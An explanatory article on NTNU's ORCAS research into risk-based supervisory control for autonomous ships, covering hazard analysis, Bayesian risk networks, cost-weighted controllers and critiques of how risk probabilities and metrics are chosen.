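# Ingrid Bouwer Utne and Thomas Johansen on risk-based control systems for autonomous ships

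## Why an autonomous ship needs to assess its own risk

On an autonomous ship, the control system makes some or all of the decisions that a crew would otherwise make. Regulators call such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). Part of a crew's work is to judge danger as it changes. An officer on the bridge who sees fog coming in or traffic getting heavier slows down or takes a wider turn. Since 2018, Ingrid Bouwer Utne, Thomas Johansen and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have worked on building a version of that judgement into the control system. In their approach, which they call supervisory risk control, the system itself assesses risk during operation and acts to limit it.

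The assessment comes from an online risk model, which is updated during the voyage with measurements and other current information. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) connected such a model to a controller that chooses a ship's machinery, control mode and speed. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) compared the system's behaviour with that of a crewed ship on two coastal routes.

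### The ORCAS project

Utne is professor of marine safety and risk at NTNU's Department of Marine Technology and a former operations officer on Norwegian navy frigates. She sat on the committee for an official Norwegian report on cruise traffic after the *Viking Sky*, with nearly 1,400 people on board, almost ran aground in a storm in 2019 (Norwegian SciTech News, *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, 2024).

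Utne managed the project behind most of this work, ORCAS, short for "Online risk management and risk control for autonomous ships". According to NTNU's *ORCAS* page, the project aimed to develop automatic sailing systems and power and propulsion systems that can detect and follow up deviations and potential hazards. The page says it began in 2018 but gives both 2023 and 2024 as the end date. NTNU's partners were Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies control systems for ships, and DNV, a classification society, which writes technical rules for ships and certifies vessels against them. The two companies financed ORCAS together with the Research Council of Norway, which contributed through its maritime programme, MAROFF. A sister project, described on NTNU's *UNLOCK* page, applied the same idea to aerial drones and underwater robots.

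ORCAS paid for three doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, Børge Rokseth. Thomas Johansen, with Utne as main supervisor, worked on the risk model and the controller, and finished a thesis on risk-based control of autonomous surface ships in 2024. Tobias Torben, under Asgeir Sørensen, studied formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for designing and verifying systems. Torben's thesis (2023) includes a way to automate large-scale testing in simulation. Simon Blindheim's main supervisor was Tor Arne Johansen, a professor of engineering cybernetics who is easily confused with Thomas Johansen. In *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships*, Blindheim (2023) built software that reads electronic navigational charts (digital charts holding depths, coastline and obstacles) and used it to plan paths that take risk into account. The three students and their main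 supervisors combined all of this work in the 2023 paper on the coastal routes.

Kongsberg Maritime and DNV, two of the project's three funders, have a commercial interest in autonomous ships, so a finding that these ships can operate safely would suit them. Kongsberg Maritime owns a research project on controlling autonomous ships from land, which IFE's *Onshore supervision of autonomous ships* describes. The European Maritime Safety Agency has contracted DNV to develop a risk assessment tool for such ships. Jon Arne Glomsrud, DNV's contact for ORCAS, also co-wrote two of the papers in Torben's thesis.

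### Risk analysis ashore, judgement at sea

*Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) points out that the shipping industry uses most current risk analysis methods in the design phase, not to control risk during operation. The International Maritime Organization's proposed acceptance criteria for new ships limit fatality risk to 10⁻⁴ per year for crew and 10⁻⁵ for passengers and third parties. A designer can check a ship against these limits, but they are of little use to an officer deciding whether to slow down in the next ten minutes.

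A conventional ship has fairly simple alarms and otherwise relies on its crew to perceive and understand what is happening. As control systems take over more decisions, the system or an operator on shore needs this awareness instead. Stopping whenever something looks wrong is a poor substitute. According to the project record of the Research Council of Norway, shutting a ship down and restarting it because of hazards caused by automatic systems, including false alarms, is neither economically viable nor acceptable from a risk perspective. According to the same record, advanced control systems also bring new types of failure, through interlocks that designers did not foresee.

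Crews misjudge risk as well. In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the 250-metre tanker *TS Sola* northwest of Bergen. Neither the outgoing nor the incoming officer of the watch had realised that the other vessel was a tanker, and the operator at the traffic centre ashore had forgotten to plot the frigate's course. Utne told Norwegian SciTech News that better decision support could have made such mistakes less likely, but that AI and autonomous systems are not adequate safeguards on their own.

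In the same interview, Utne criticised how engineers usually build autonomous systems. They may work on control algorithms for a long time before anyone analyses the risks, and the risk factor they typically use is the distance to other vessels, which reveals little about the danger of fire, capsizing or running aground. Utne said she knew of no other group that starts from the risk analysis when it programs the control system. The 2020 paper cites earlier methods that updated risk estimates with live data, in offshore drilling and subsea pipelines among other applications. Its claim to novelty is that none of those methods served supervisory risk control or autonomous ships.

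### Hazards, events and consequences

A cargo ship is sailing through a narrow fairway, with a shoal on one side and wind blowing towards it. The shoal and the wind are a hazard, a source of possible harm. The engine stops, and the ship drifts too close to the shoal. This loss of safe distance is the hazardous event. The crew may still restart the engine or drop anchor in time. If they fail, the ship grounds, and the consequences may include a torn hull, spilled fuel and injured people.

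Risk combines the likelihood of such a chain with the severity of its outcome. Utne and colleagues take their formal definition from the standard ISO 31000, where risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and people often express it as the consequences of an event and the associated likelihood. They use the term only for major accidents, which excludes a fall on deck or a tiny deviation from the planned route.

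Analysts often draw the chain as a bow tie, with the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The causes might be a stopped engine, a wrong position estimate or a turn made too late. Measures on the left prevent the event, and measures on the right, such as evacuation or calling a tug, limit the damage. The 2020 framework deals only with the left side, because its purpose is to let the ship make decisions that prevent the event. In its collision case study, the hazardous event is the ship's failure to keep a safe distance from obstacles, which may or may not lead to a collision. This choice gives earlier warnings, but a model of the left side alone rates a drifting ship the same whether its tanks are full of crude oil or empty.

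Researchers also disagree about whether these risks can be quantified reliably. The thesis *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* shares Utne's criticism that safety work tends to come after the design, but it argues that accurate quantitative estimates are not feasible for autonomous ships because there is little data on their performance and they contain so much complex software. Utne and colleagues accept that data is scarce and propose combining measurements and historical records with expert judgement. If the estimates for two speeds are wrong by the same factor, a controller can still compare them, but a regulator can't rely on them to decide whether the ship meets an absolute limit.

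### Levels of autonomy and layers of control

The system's level of autonomy determines how much of this judgement it must make itself. Utne and colleagues use a four-level scale, and note that other authors define the levels differently.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic operation (remote control) | A person gives the commands and the system carries them out |
| 2 | Management by consent | The system proposes an action and a person approves it |
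| 3 | Semi-autonomous, or management by exception | The system acts and a person steps in when necessary |
| 4 | Highly autonomous | The system plans and replans the operation itself |

A single ship can have functions at several levels, and the level can change between departure, transit and docking. In the paper's case study, a guidance system that merely relays a remote operator's commands is at level 1. If the operator supplies only the destination for a leg of the voyage and the system plans the route, the level is 4, or 3 if the operator must approve the result. (Going by the names, level 2 would seem to fit that last case better, so the boundaries are loose.)

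The control system has three layers. The supervisory layer at the top defines and plans the mission, and replans it when conditions change. The guidance layer below it handles the waypoints and reference commands that the ship should follow. The execution layer at the bottom controls the engines, rudders and thrusters. If the weather worsens on the way to port, for example, the supervisory layer may replan the mission at a lower speed. The guidance layer then issues a new speed reference, and the execution layer reduces the thrust.

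Utne and colleagues hold that designers must consider risk in all three layers, but they place supervisory risk control in the top one, where the system makes deliberate choices. The risk module therefore leaves the autopilot and engine controls in place and changes the instructions they receive.

### Risk control by people and by the system

The 2020 paper describes two modes of risk control as equally important. In one, the human operator and the organisation around the ship supervise the system and manage the risk. In the other, the autonomous system manages the risk itself, and only this mode is called supervisory risk control. Human control dominates at low levels of autonomy, and system control dominates at high levels. A ship may switch between the two modes during a voyage, depending on the situation and the phase of the operation.

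An experienced officer can interpret a vague warning from a risk model. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* that when the control system makes the decisions, the model's output must be directly useful for them. In practice, someone has to reduce the output to a risk metric, a quantity the system can use to compare its options.

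Automation does not remove the human mode. *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems* (2019) examined remotely operated underwater vehicles and a complex surface vessel, and found several operational states across two or three levels of autonomy, each with significantly different risks for operators to manage in real time. *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* likewise found that operators contribute actively to safety and are more than a backup. Utne's next project, BREACH, which runs from December 2025 to the end of 2029, addresses the connection between the two modes. She told Norwegian SciTech News, in *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter* (2024), that operators should be able to see the system's risk assessments. NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH* page states that there is not yet a fundamental framework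 for giving risk-based control and decision support to both the system and its supervisors, a problem that ORCAS left open by its own leader's account.

Supervisory risk control is broader in scope than fault-tolerant control, an existing technique that can look the same. Fault-tolerant control diagnoses faults inside the system, mainly in the execution layer, and reduces their consequences. If one thruster fails, for example, the controller redistributes the work among the others. Supervisory risk control also has to deal with danger when nothing on board has broken, such as another vessel on a collision course. Utne and colleagues add that it involves the ability to learn, adapt and improve. This second distinction is weaker, since their framework updates its estimates as data arrives but contains no procedure for learning.

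The most similar existing tool they name is used in dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place with its thrusters. The tool continually calculates whether the ship could keep its position after any single failure in the thruster or power systems, and alerts the crew if not. However, it assumes static conditions and includes no risk model.

### Two methods behind the risk model

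The NTNU group uses Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to work out what the risk model should contain. In many older methods, the analyst breaks a system into components and considers how each might fail. This works less well for a ship run by software, because a single program can act across machinery that designers had deliberately kept separate. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control the system adequately. The analyst first looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are wrong, missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The analyst then looks for the circumstances that could produce them. For example, if the guidance system issues a new route around a shoal too late, that is an unsafe control action even if every component works as specified. The results of STPA are in words, so a controller cannot use them directly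 in calculations.

The numbers come from a Bayesian belief network (BBN), a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow runs from a parent node to a child node that it influences. Every child has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. With invented figures, let the chance that a ship strays from its track be 1% in calm weather and 10% in a storm, and let the forecast put the chance of a storm at 20%. The network then gives

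0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Once the wind sensors confirm a storm, the figure rises to 10%. The calculation also runs backwards: if the only news is that the ship has strayed, the probability of a storm goes up from 20% to 0.020 / 0.028, about 71%.

The systematic review found these two methods to be the most widely used risk assessment tools in risk-based design of autonomous ships. The NTNU group went further by deriving the network from the hazard analysis and running it inside the control system. The number of probabilities the network needs limits how detailed it can be. If every parent has three states, a child with two parents needs probabilities for nine combinations, and a child with six parents needs them for 729.

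## How the risk model is built from a hazard analysis

Before 2020, analysts had used STPA to find hazards on autonomous ships and BBNs to model risk for underwater vehicles, but they had no systematic procedure for building a BBN from STPA results. They usually relied on judgement to decide the structure of a risk network. Some researchers based it on accident reports, but very few exist for autonomous ships. In the framework of Utne and colleagues, the analyst derives both the nodes of the network and the arrows between them from the hazard analysis. The analyst works through four STPA steps (S1 to S4), then five steps that turn the results into a network (B1 to B5).

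Their case study concerns an unmanned ship on a planned route, with a human supervisor in a control centre ashore. The ship may change its route or speed to avoid an obstacle or bad weather. The unsafe command used throughout the example is a new trajectory from the guidance system that would bring an obstacle inside the ship's safety domain, the zone around the ship that must stay clear.

### From the whole ship to one unsafe command

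In step S1, the analyst describes the ship as a hierarchy of controllers. The remote operator plans and supervises the voyage, the guidance system adapts the trajectory to live data, and the execution control runs the automatic sailing, positioning and power systems. Sensors detect, track and classify obstacles and measure the ship's own position and motion. Utne and colleagues narrow the analysis to one responsibility of the guidance system, updating the trajectory, and ask what information it needs to do this well. By brainstorming, they identified eight "process variables", including the intentions, signals, type and movement of an obstacle and the minimum safe distance to it. In the later steps, the analyst looks for ways these variables could be wrong, so a variable that nobody thought of is likely to be missing from the risk model too.

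Step S2 defines the accident as a collision with an obstacle and the hazard as the ship not keeping a safe distance. The matching safety constraint is that the ship must keep its safety domain free of obstacles.

In step S3, the analyst checks each general way in which a command can be unsafe. Wrong duration drops out here, because a trajectory update happens at a single moment. Four unsafe control actions remain:

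- the new trajectory would bring an obstacle into the safety domain (UCA-1)
- the new trajectory is safe, but the ship does not follow it
- no update comes when the ship needs one
- the update comes too late.

The case study develops only UCA-1.

In step S4, Utne and colleagues describe seven scenarios in which the guidance system could issue such a trajectory. In the first, the system plans around the predicted movements of nearby vessels, and one of them suddenly moves differently. That vessel may signal unclearly or not at all. If it has lost power, it will not give way as the collision regulations require. In dense traffic, it may have to avoid something that the autonomous ship's sensors cannot detect. But a slow oil tanker is fairly easy to predict over the next few minutes because it cannot turn quickly.

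The analyst also has to decide how much detail to include. One of the other scenarios depends on how reliably the ship estimates its own position. A simple model gives this reliability a fixed value based on the quality of the equipment. A more detailed one monitors the noise in each sensor and responds to loss of the satellite signal. Utne and colleagues give no criterion for when to stop adding detail, because STPA has no established way to rank control actions by importance.

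### From scenarios to nodes

Most of the network's structure comes from the hazard analysis. In step B1, the hazard becomes the end node, "own ship does not maintain safe distance to obstacle", and UCA-1 becomes its parent. In step B2, each scenario becomes a high-level risk influencing factor, a condition that changes the level of risk. For example, the scenario of unanticipated behaviour becomes the node "prediction of obstacle intention". In step B3, the causes of each scenario become input nodes. The prediction node's inputs are the obstacle's type, signalling, technical condition and manoeuvrability, the traffic density, and the type of traffic situation.

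By default, every high-level factor has an arrow to the unsafe control action. The analyst then reconsiders each arrow and, in the case study, redirects two of them. Suppose the ship's software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship. The ship may still track the iceberg's position correctly, but the guidance system will wrongly predict that the iceberg will take action to avoid a collision. Misclassification therefore leads to the unsafe trajectory through a wrong prediction, so its arrow goes to "prediction of obstacle intention" instead of to UCA-1. Utne and colleagues treat errors in the obstacle's estimated position and speed the same way.

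This reasoning may leave out a second effect of misclassification. The hazard analysis also lists the minimum safe distance among the relevant variables. If a ship keeps farther from some types of obstacle than from others, a wrong label could directly cause it to keep the wrong distance, even when it predicts the obstacle's movement correctly. The network has no arrow for this effect. Readers can find such gaps easily because they can trace every arrow back to a sentence in the hazard analysis, but the procedure does not prevent them.

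### States and probability tables

In step B4, the analyst gives each node a set of possible states and fills in the conditional probability tables. Utne and colleagues suggest states, based partly on earlier studies of collision risk, but don't specify the probabilities. The suggested states determine the number of combinations in each table.

| High-level factor | Parents (number of states) | Combinations |
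|---|---|---|
| Prediction of obstacle intention | Obstacle type (6), traffic density (3), traffic situation (3), signalling (2), technical condition (3), manoeuvrability (3), estimate of obstacle's motion (3), obstacle classification (3) | 8,748 |
| Estimate of own ship's position and motion | Reliability of the estimate (3), weather (5) | 15 |
| Estimate of obstacle's motion | Weather (5), visibility (3), reliability of tracking (3) | 45 |
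| Obstacle classification | Visibility (3), reliability of classification (3), obstacle type (6) | 54 |
| Obstacle detection time | Reliability of detection (3), traffic density (3), own speed (3), obstacle speed (3) | 81 |
| Feasible navigational options | Traffic density (3), width of safe area (3), own manoeuvrability (2), weather (5) | 90 |
| Trajectory following | Own speed (3), weather (5), turn radius (2), own manoeuvrability (2) | 60 |

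The six inputs to "prediction of obstacle intention" alone give

6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 972

combinations. The two arrows moved in step B2 add two parents with three states each, which multiplies the figure by nine, to 8,748. The other six tables have 345 combinations between them. The prediction itself can be correct, imprecise or incorrect, so each combination requires two probabilities, with the third following because they add up to one. That makes 17,496 numbers for a single node.

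Moving the arrows made the network represent more accurately how accidents happen, but it also made the network larger. With both arrows pointing at UCA-1, the tables for UCA-1 and for the prediction would have had 1,458 and 972 combinations, 2,430 in all. With the arrows moved, they have 162 and 8,748, or 8,910 in all. Utne and colleagues note that an obstacle's manoeuvrability depends on its type and technical condition. If technical condition acted only through manoeuvrability, an analyst could reduce the largest table to 2,916 combinations.

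The model's states also don't capture everything in the hazard analysis. In the analysis, "type of traffic situation" distinguishes disorganised traffic from an orderly flow in one direction, but the suggested states are overtaking, crossing and head-on, which describe an encounter between two ships. The six obstacle types are cargo, offshore, fishing, passenger, yacht and stationary, so the iceberg, which drifts, has no obvious state. Weather must be one of good, storm, rain, windy or fog, although a storm usually brings both rain and wind. Utne and colleagues say that the states need further validation once someone collects data for the tables.

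### Live data and unfinished work

Step B5 turns the network into an online risk model. The analyst decides which nodes the ship can measure during the voyage, which must rely on historical data or expert judgement, and how often to update each one. Traffic density, for instance, needs frequent updates. If an important node has no data source, the ship may need a new sensor. Utne and colleagues also say that the probability tables could change with the operating conditions, but they do not work out how.

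Live data can be uncertain. An obstacle's type, for example, comes only from the ship's own classification software. If the software mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship and the control system enters that classification as a fact, the network will treat the obstacle as a cargo ship with complete certainty. Ruochen Yang, another of Utne's doctoral students, later addressed uncertain evidence, among other problems, in the thesis *Methods and models for analyzing and controlling the safety in operations* (2023), which proposes a general framework for online risk models of autonomous marine systems.

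The network in the 2020 paper cannot yet calculate anything because its probability tables are not filled in. Utne and colleagues did not validate it or do a sensitivity analysis, which would test how strongly the result reacts to each input. The network covers one unsafe control action out of four, within one responsibility of one controller. Modeling the whole hazard would require merging a network for each unsafe control action, and nodes such as traffic density would appear in several of them. Utne and colleagues left this merging for later work. The paper does demonstrate that an analyst can get from a hazard analysis to a network by explicit steps, which was its stated purpose.

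### What the 2022 and 2023 models added

Johansen and Utne extended the procedure and used the model's output as a metric in the supervisory risk controller. This software component chooses the ship's settings based on the metric and operating cost. A risk model can guide the choice of machinery, control mode and speed only if its result changes with each of them. The 2020 network's result would change with speed, which affects both the time available to detect obstacles and the ship's ability to follow a trajectory. The network has no node for machinery or control mode. The closest node is the ship's own manoeuvrability, which is either adequate or inadequate.

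For the 2023 system, Johansen and colleagues again derived the network from STPA and combined it with the chart-reading software, which supplies accurate information about the ship's surroundings. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* that this network also has severity nodes. A severity node gives the probability of each level of harm, so a model with these nodes can distinguish a full tanker from an empty one, which the 2020 framework could not do.

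Gezer, Kaya and two co-authors, one of them Utne, published the network and parameters of their own model, so it is a useful example of how to fill in the tables, though its values are not those of the 2023 system. The model supports a route planner, which they tested in a simulated entry to Kristiansund harbour. Its inputs include water depth, distance to shore and how close another vessel will come. The software sorts the distance to the other vessel into five equal bins between 0 and 100 metres and puts anything larger in the top bin. Intermediate nodes combine the inputs into ratings such as "negligible" or "critical", and others represent whether the ship could still escape by other means. These lead to a collision node and a grounding node, each with its own severity node. Available rescue resources reduce the severity.

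Gezer and colleagues used ranked nodes, so nobody had to write out thousands of probabilities for this network. In this technique, a formula generates a node's whole probability table from one weight per parent and a variance. The weight sets how strongly the parent shifts the node up or down, and the variance sets how uncertain that influence is. A node with eight parents, such as "prediction of obstacle intention", would need nine numbers instead of 17,496. The technique has two limitations: one formula has to describe every combination of parent states, and the states must have an order. Low, medium and high visibility are already ordered, but an analyst would first have to rank cargo ship, fishing boat and yacht by something like predictability.

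The severity nodes need numbers of their own. Gezer and colleagues use five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. A critical outcome includes a hull breach, serious injuries or a small fuel spill, and a catastrophic one includes loss of life or of the ship. The risk index for an event is the average weight, using the probabilities from the network, divided by 256. With invented figures, a 4% chance of a critical grounding gives

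0.04 × 64 / 256 = 0.010,

and a 1.2% chance of a catastrophic one gives 0.012, so the planner would prefer the first. If the weight for "critical" were 128 instead of 64, the first figure would double to 0.020 and the preference would reverse. Gezer and colleagues describe these weights as design parameters. They also set the weights and variances of the ranked nodes themselves, and suggest that a structured survey of experts might change them.

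### Can anyone know these probabilities?

In the thesis *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, Åsa Hoem holds that accurate numbers are out of reach for these ships, and also rejects calculating their risk as probability times consequence. Hoem would use risk assessment to improve a design while it is being developed, with future operators taking part, instead of checking a finished design against a numerical target. This objection applies to step B4 but not to steps S1 to S4, which produce only words.

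DNV came to a similar view when it developed its risk assessment tool for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It expected many of the risks of autonomous ships to come from software. Because the probability of software failures is inherently difficult to predict, DNV abandoned the classical definition of risk as a function of probability and consequence. The 2020 network depends on such probabilities, since four of its inputs are the reliability of software functions that detect, track and classify obstacles and estimate the ship's position.

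Gezer and colleagues define the probabilities in their network as degrees of belief, given background knowledge that includes the network's structure and the judgements behind its tables. They did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they state that its values are for comparing situations and are not accident frequencies for the area. On this view, a modeller without accident data can still reasonably believe that a narrow passage in fog is riskier than a wide one in sunshine, and a ship that acts on that belief will do better than one that ignores the difference. They concede that the network does not express how uncertain the background knowledge is.

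This is a fair answer when the ship only has to pick the less risky of two options and the errors affect both equally. But the errors may affect one option more than the other. If the experts underestimate how badly fog degrades obstacle classification, the model can favour a foggy route over a clear one with slightly more traffic, and calling the probabilities beliefs does not make that choice safer.

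The reply is weaker still when the ship trades risk against money. Suppose slowing down costs €400 in lost time and reduces the chance of a grounding from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, and a grounding costs €10 million. Slowing down then avoids an expected loss of

(0.00010 − 0.00004) × €10,000,000 = €600,

which is worth €400. Now suppose that both probabilities are three times too high. The slower speed is still the safer one, and by the same ratio, but the expected saving is only €200 and the ship should keep its speed. The ranking by risk survived the error and the decision did not. Any overestimate of more than 50% would have been enough to change it.

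The published settings of the Kristiansund planner show the same sensitivity, with distance in place of money. Leaving aside its penalty for turning, the planner gives each metre a weight of 0.1 + 90*r*, where *r* is the risk index. At an index of 0.01, a metre has a weight of 1.0, ten times that of a metre with no risk, so the planner would accept a risk-free detour up to ten times as long as the direct route. If the index for the same water were 0.001, the longest acceptable detour would be 1.9 times the direct distance. An error that scaled every index by the same factor would still leave the direct route ranked as riskier than the detour, but it would send the ship a very different way.

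A designer can compensate by adjusting the price of risk until the ship behaves sensibly. This is workable, but the price then corrects for unknown errors in the probabilities and no longer represents the cost of an accident. The problem remains without a network. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (Blindheim, Tor Arne Johansen and Utne, 2023) converts the results of a qualitative risk analysis directly into a numerical optimisation problem, but someone still has to choose how to weight each risk term against the other objectives. Utne and colleagues had already called defining such cost functions a major challenge in 2020. A controller that balances risk against fuel and delay needs probabilities that are roughly right in absolute terms, and the case for treating them as degrees of belief does not establish that they are.

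## How the controller weighs risk against operating cost

Johansen and Utne's supervisory risk controller chooses the ship's machinery system, control mode and speed. The online risk model uses current information to calculate a new value for the risk metric, and the controller weighs that value against operating cost before choosing a combination. It repeats this process when conditions change.

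The controller has to compare combinations of machinery system, control mode and speed because the three choices affect one another. A speed that is reasonable with a spare engine running may be too risky without one. A hypothetical ship with three machinery systems, two control modes and five speeds would have 30 combinations, few enough to run each one through the risk model.

Johansen and Utne report that in their 2022 case study, in which a ship followed a route in changing conditions, the controller chose the optimum machinery, control mode and speed to keep the ship under safe control. The optimum is the combination with the lowest total calculated from the controller's own risk model and cost figures, so it can still be the wrong choice if the model omits a hazard. They also conclude that the controller makes better and more informed decisions than existing ship control systems. Its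 decisions are more informed by design, since it has a risk estimate that an ordinary autopilot lacks, but showing that they are better would require evidence about what happens to ships that use it.

### A worked example

The simplest way to weigh risk against operating cost is to express both in money. For each option, the controller multiplies the probability of an accident by the loss it would cause, then adds the operating cost. It chooses the option with the lowest total. In the invented figures below, only the speed varies and a grounding costs €1,000,000.

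| Situation | Speed | Probability of grounding | Expected loss | Operating cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near shore | Fast | 0.002 | €2,000 | €1,500 | €3,500 |
| Near shore | Slow | 0.0005 | €500 | €2,200 | €2,700 |
| Open water | Fast | 0.0001 | €100 | €1,500 | €1,600 |
| Open water | Slow | 0.00005 | €50 | €2,200 | €2,250 |

The ship slows down near shore and speeds up in open water, much as a sensible officer would. But the result depends on the assumed loss. Slowing down always costs an extra €700. Near shore it lowers the probability of grounding by 0.0015, so it pays only if a grounding costs more than

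700 / 0.0015 ≈ €467,000.

If the designer had put the loss at €400,000, the totals near shore would be €2,300 for fast and €2,400 for slow, and the ship would keep its speed. In open water the threshold is €14 million. With any figure between the two thresholds, the ship sensibly slows down near shore and keeps its speed in open water, so the designer has plenty of room for error in these two situations. The designer has much less room on a stretch of coast where slowing down lowers the probability by 0.0005. The threshold there is €1.4 million, so a ship would keep its speed if its designer put the loss at €1 million, but slow down if the figure were €2 million.

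### Risk without probabilities

Blindheim tried two other ways of including risk in a cost function. The first, in *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, uses model predictive control, without a Bayesian network or accident probabilities. The controller predicts the ship's motion over a fixed period, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, applies the first command and then starts again. In the simulations, it predicted 20 minutes ahead in 30-second steps, and each search took less than a second on average.

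The cost has terms for straying from the planned path, for using power and for risk. Each risk term has the form

μe^(−ζs),

where *s* is the distance by which the ship exceeds a required separation from land or shallow water, and μ and ζ are constants that the designer tunes. If ζ were 0.01 per metre, an invented value, every 100 metres closer to a shoal would multiply the term by about 2.7. Distant land therefore hardly counts, and a nearby reef outweighs everything else.

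Blindheim, Tor Arne Johansen and Utne took the risk terms from a hazard analysis and ranked them with risk priority numbers. For each safety requirement, they scored severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the scores. Keeping the basic separation scored 9 × 4 × 3 = 108, an extra safety margin scored 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and allowing for wind that pushes the ship towards an obstacle scored 9 × 6 × 4 = 216. The designer uses these numbers only as a starting point for μ and ζ, then adjusts both in simulation until the ship behaves well.

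As printed, the wind term seems to lower the cost when the onshore wind strengthens, which is the opposite of the effect the paper describes. The term multiplies the distance to the obstacle by a factor that grows with the onshore wind, so a stronger wind increases *s*, and a larger *s* lowers the cost. The term still pushes the ship away from a downwind shore, because the cost rises as the distance shrinks, but its value is a poor measure of the wind's danger.

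The search penalizes coming closer than the required separation but doesn't forbid it, so the ship may do so if the alternatives score worse. Blindheim and his co-authors chose this partly because a strict limit can leave the software without a solution, and partly because deliberately running aground is sometimes better than losing the ship. After the search, the system carries out the planned command only if the calculated risk is within a maximum set by operators ashore. Otherwise, Blindheim's team assumes, the ship takes emergency measures or hands control to a person.

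### When the engine stops near shore

Model predictive control as Blindheim used it works best when costs change smoothly. A choice between machinery systems is a jump from one option to another, so Blindheim uses particle swarm optimisation for such choices in the thesis. It starts with a set of random candidate solutions and repeatedly moves them, partly at random, towards the ones that have done best. It can handle almost any cost function, but it does not guarantee the best solution.

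In *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023), Blindheim, Rokseth and Tor Arne Johansen used the method to choose a ship's route and machinery mode together. An earlier system by Rokseth and Utne chose only the machinery mode, which, according to the 2023 paper, had a limited effect on grounding risk and fuel consumption. When the system can also change the route, the ship can stay farther from land in the cheaper mode instead of running its machinery more robustly near land.

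The simulated ship was an 81.5-metre coastal cargo vessel with a main engine and two diesel generators. In its most economical mode, the main engine drives the propeller and supplies the ship's electricity, and both generators are off. In a more robust but more expensive mode, the main engine drives only the propeller, and one generator supplies the electricity. In a third mode, the generators power the propeller through an electric motor.

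The risk calculation concerns a ship that loses propulsion and drifts ashore. The software first works out the probability of losing propulsion in each short interval, using a constant failure rate for each component. It then simulates the ship drifting with no engine or steering to find out how soon it would ground. Finally, it estimates the probability that some source of power will be running again before then. Suppose that the ship would ground in four minutes and that the main engine has a 60% chance of restarting in that time. The chance of grounding after a failure is then 40%. If a generator could also restore propulsion, with an 80% chance of starting in time, the figure drops to

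0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08,

or 8%. On a route that leaves twelve minutes, both chances might rise to 90%, and the result would be 1%. (All these figures are invented.) The multiplication assumes that the two restarts fail independently, which would not hold if contaminated fuel had stopped the engine and also reached the generator.

The software multiplies the probability of grounding by the cost of grounding. Blindheim and his co-authors divide this cost into damage to the ship, the rescue fee, lost cargo, environmental damage, damage to structures on shore, and loss of reputation. The list omits injury and death, which would matter on a ship with people on board. Several of these costs should vary with the ship's position and the weather, but the total stayed constant in the simulation.

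They tested the system in an area of about 14 square kilometres near Ålesund, where the planned route ran straight across an island. The software generated a route around each side, divided each into 20 segments, and adjusted the waypoints and machinery modes. It kept the economical mode for most segments and switched to the more robust one for a few close to land. At one waypoint it moved the ship away from the shore instead, because the extra fuel was cheaper than the expected grounding loss the move avoided. It then selected the slower route, which had the lower total expected cost.

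This shows that the method can trade one kind of precaution against another, but the choice of route is weak evidence about safety. The authors describe their cost weights as ad hoc and acknowledge that they chose the weights and the setting largely to bring out interesting behaviour. They judged the resulting paths by eye. As a safeguard against bad tuning, the cost function also adds a separate penalty for being near land, whatever the wind and the machinery, so the total is not purely an expected cost in money. The model treats mode changes as free and instantaneous, so the software may switch more often than an engineer would like. One outside check on such weights is to compare the ship's behaviour with a crew's, as Johansen and colleagues did for their own system in 2023.

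### What an average leaves out

The drift calculation and the worked example both use expected loss, the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Two options can have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. In the invented comparison below, option A has a 2% chance of causing €50,000 in damage, and option B has a 0.001% chance of losing a ship and cargo worth €100 million.

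| Metric | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Value at risk (99%) | €50,000 | €0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes | €50,000 | €1,000,000 |

Value at risk at 99% is the smallest loss that the ship has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. The catastrophe in option B is much rarer than that, so this metric does not capture it. Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, includes the catastrophe, but how much weight it gets depends on where the designer sets the cut-off. With the same risk model, a controller could therefore rank the two options as equal or put either one above the other.

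Gezer and colleagues use an expected value in their route planner and acknowledge that this ignores the spread of outcomes. They name value at risk and conditional value at risk among possible replacements. An expected value can still account for aversion to disasters if the designer weights them heavily, but someone then has to decide how many damaged hulls are as bad as one lost ship.

Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, calls for metrics that combine information about space and time, cover both instantaneous and long-term risk, and account for uncertainty. A controller that minimizes only the instantaneous risk can slow the ship down and increase the total risk of a passage. Suppose a ship takes 10 minutes to pass a shoal at full speed, with a grounding risk of 3 in a million per minute. At half speed the risk falls to 2 in a million per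 minute, but the passage takes 20 minutes, so the total risk rises from 30 to 40 in a million.

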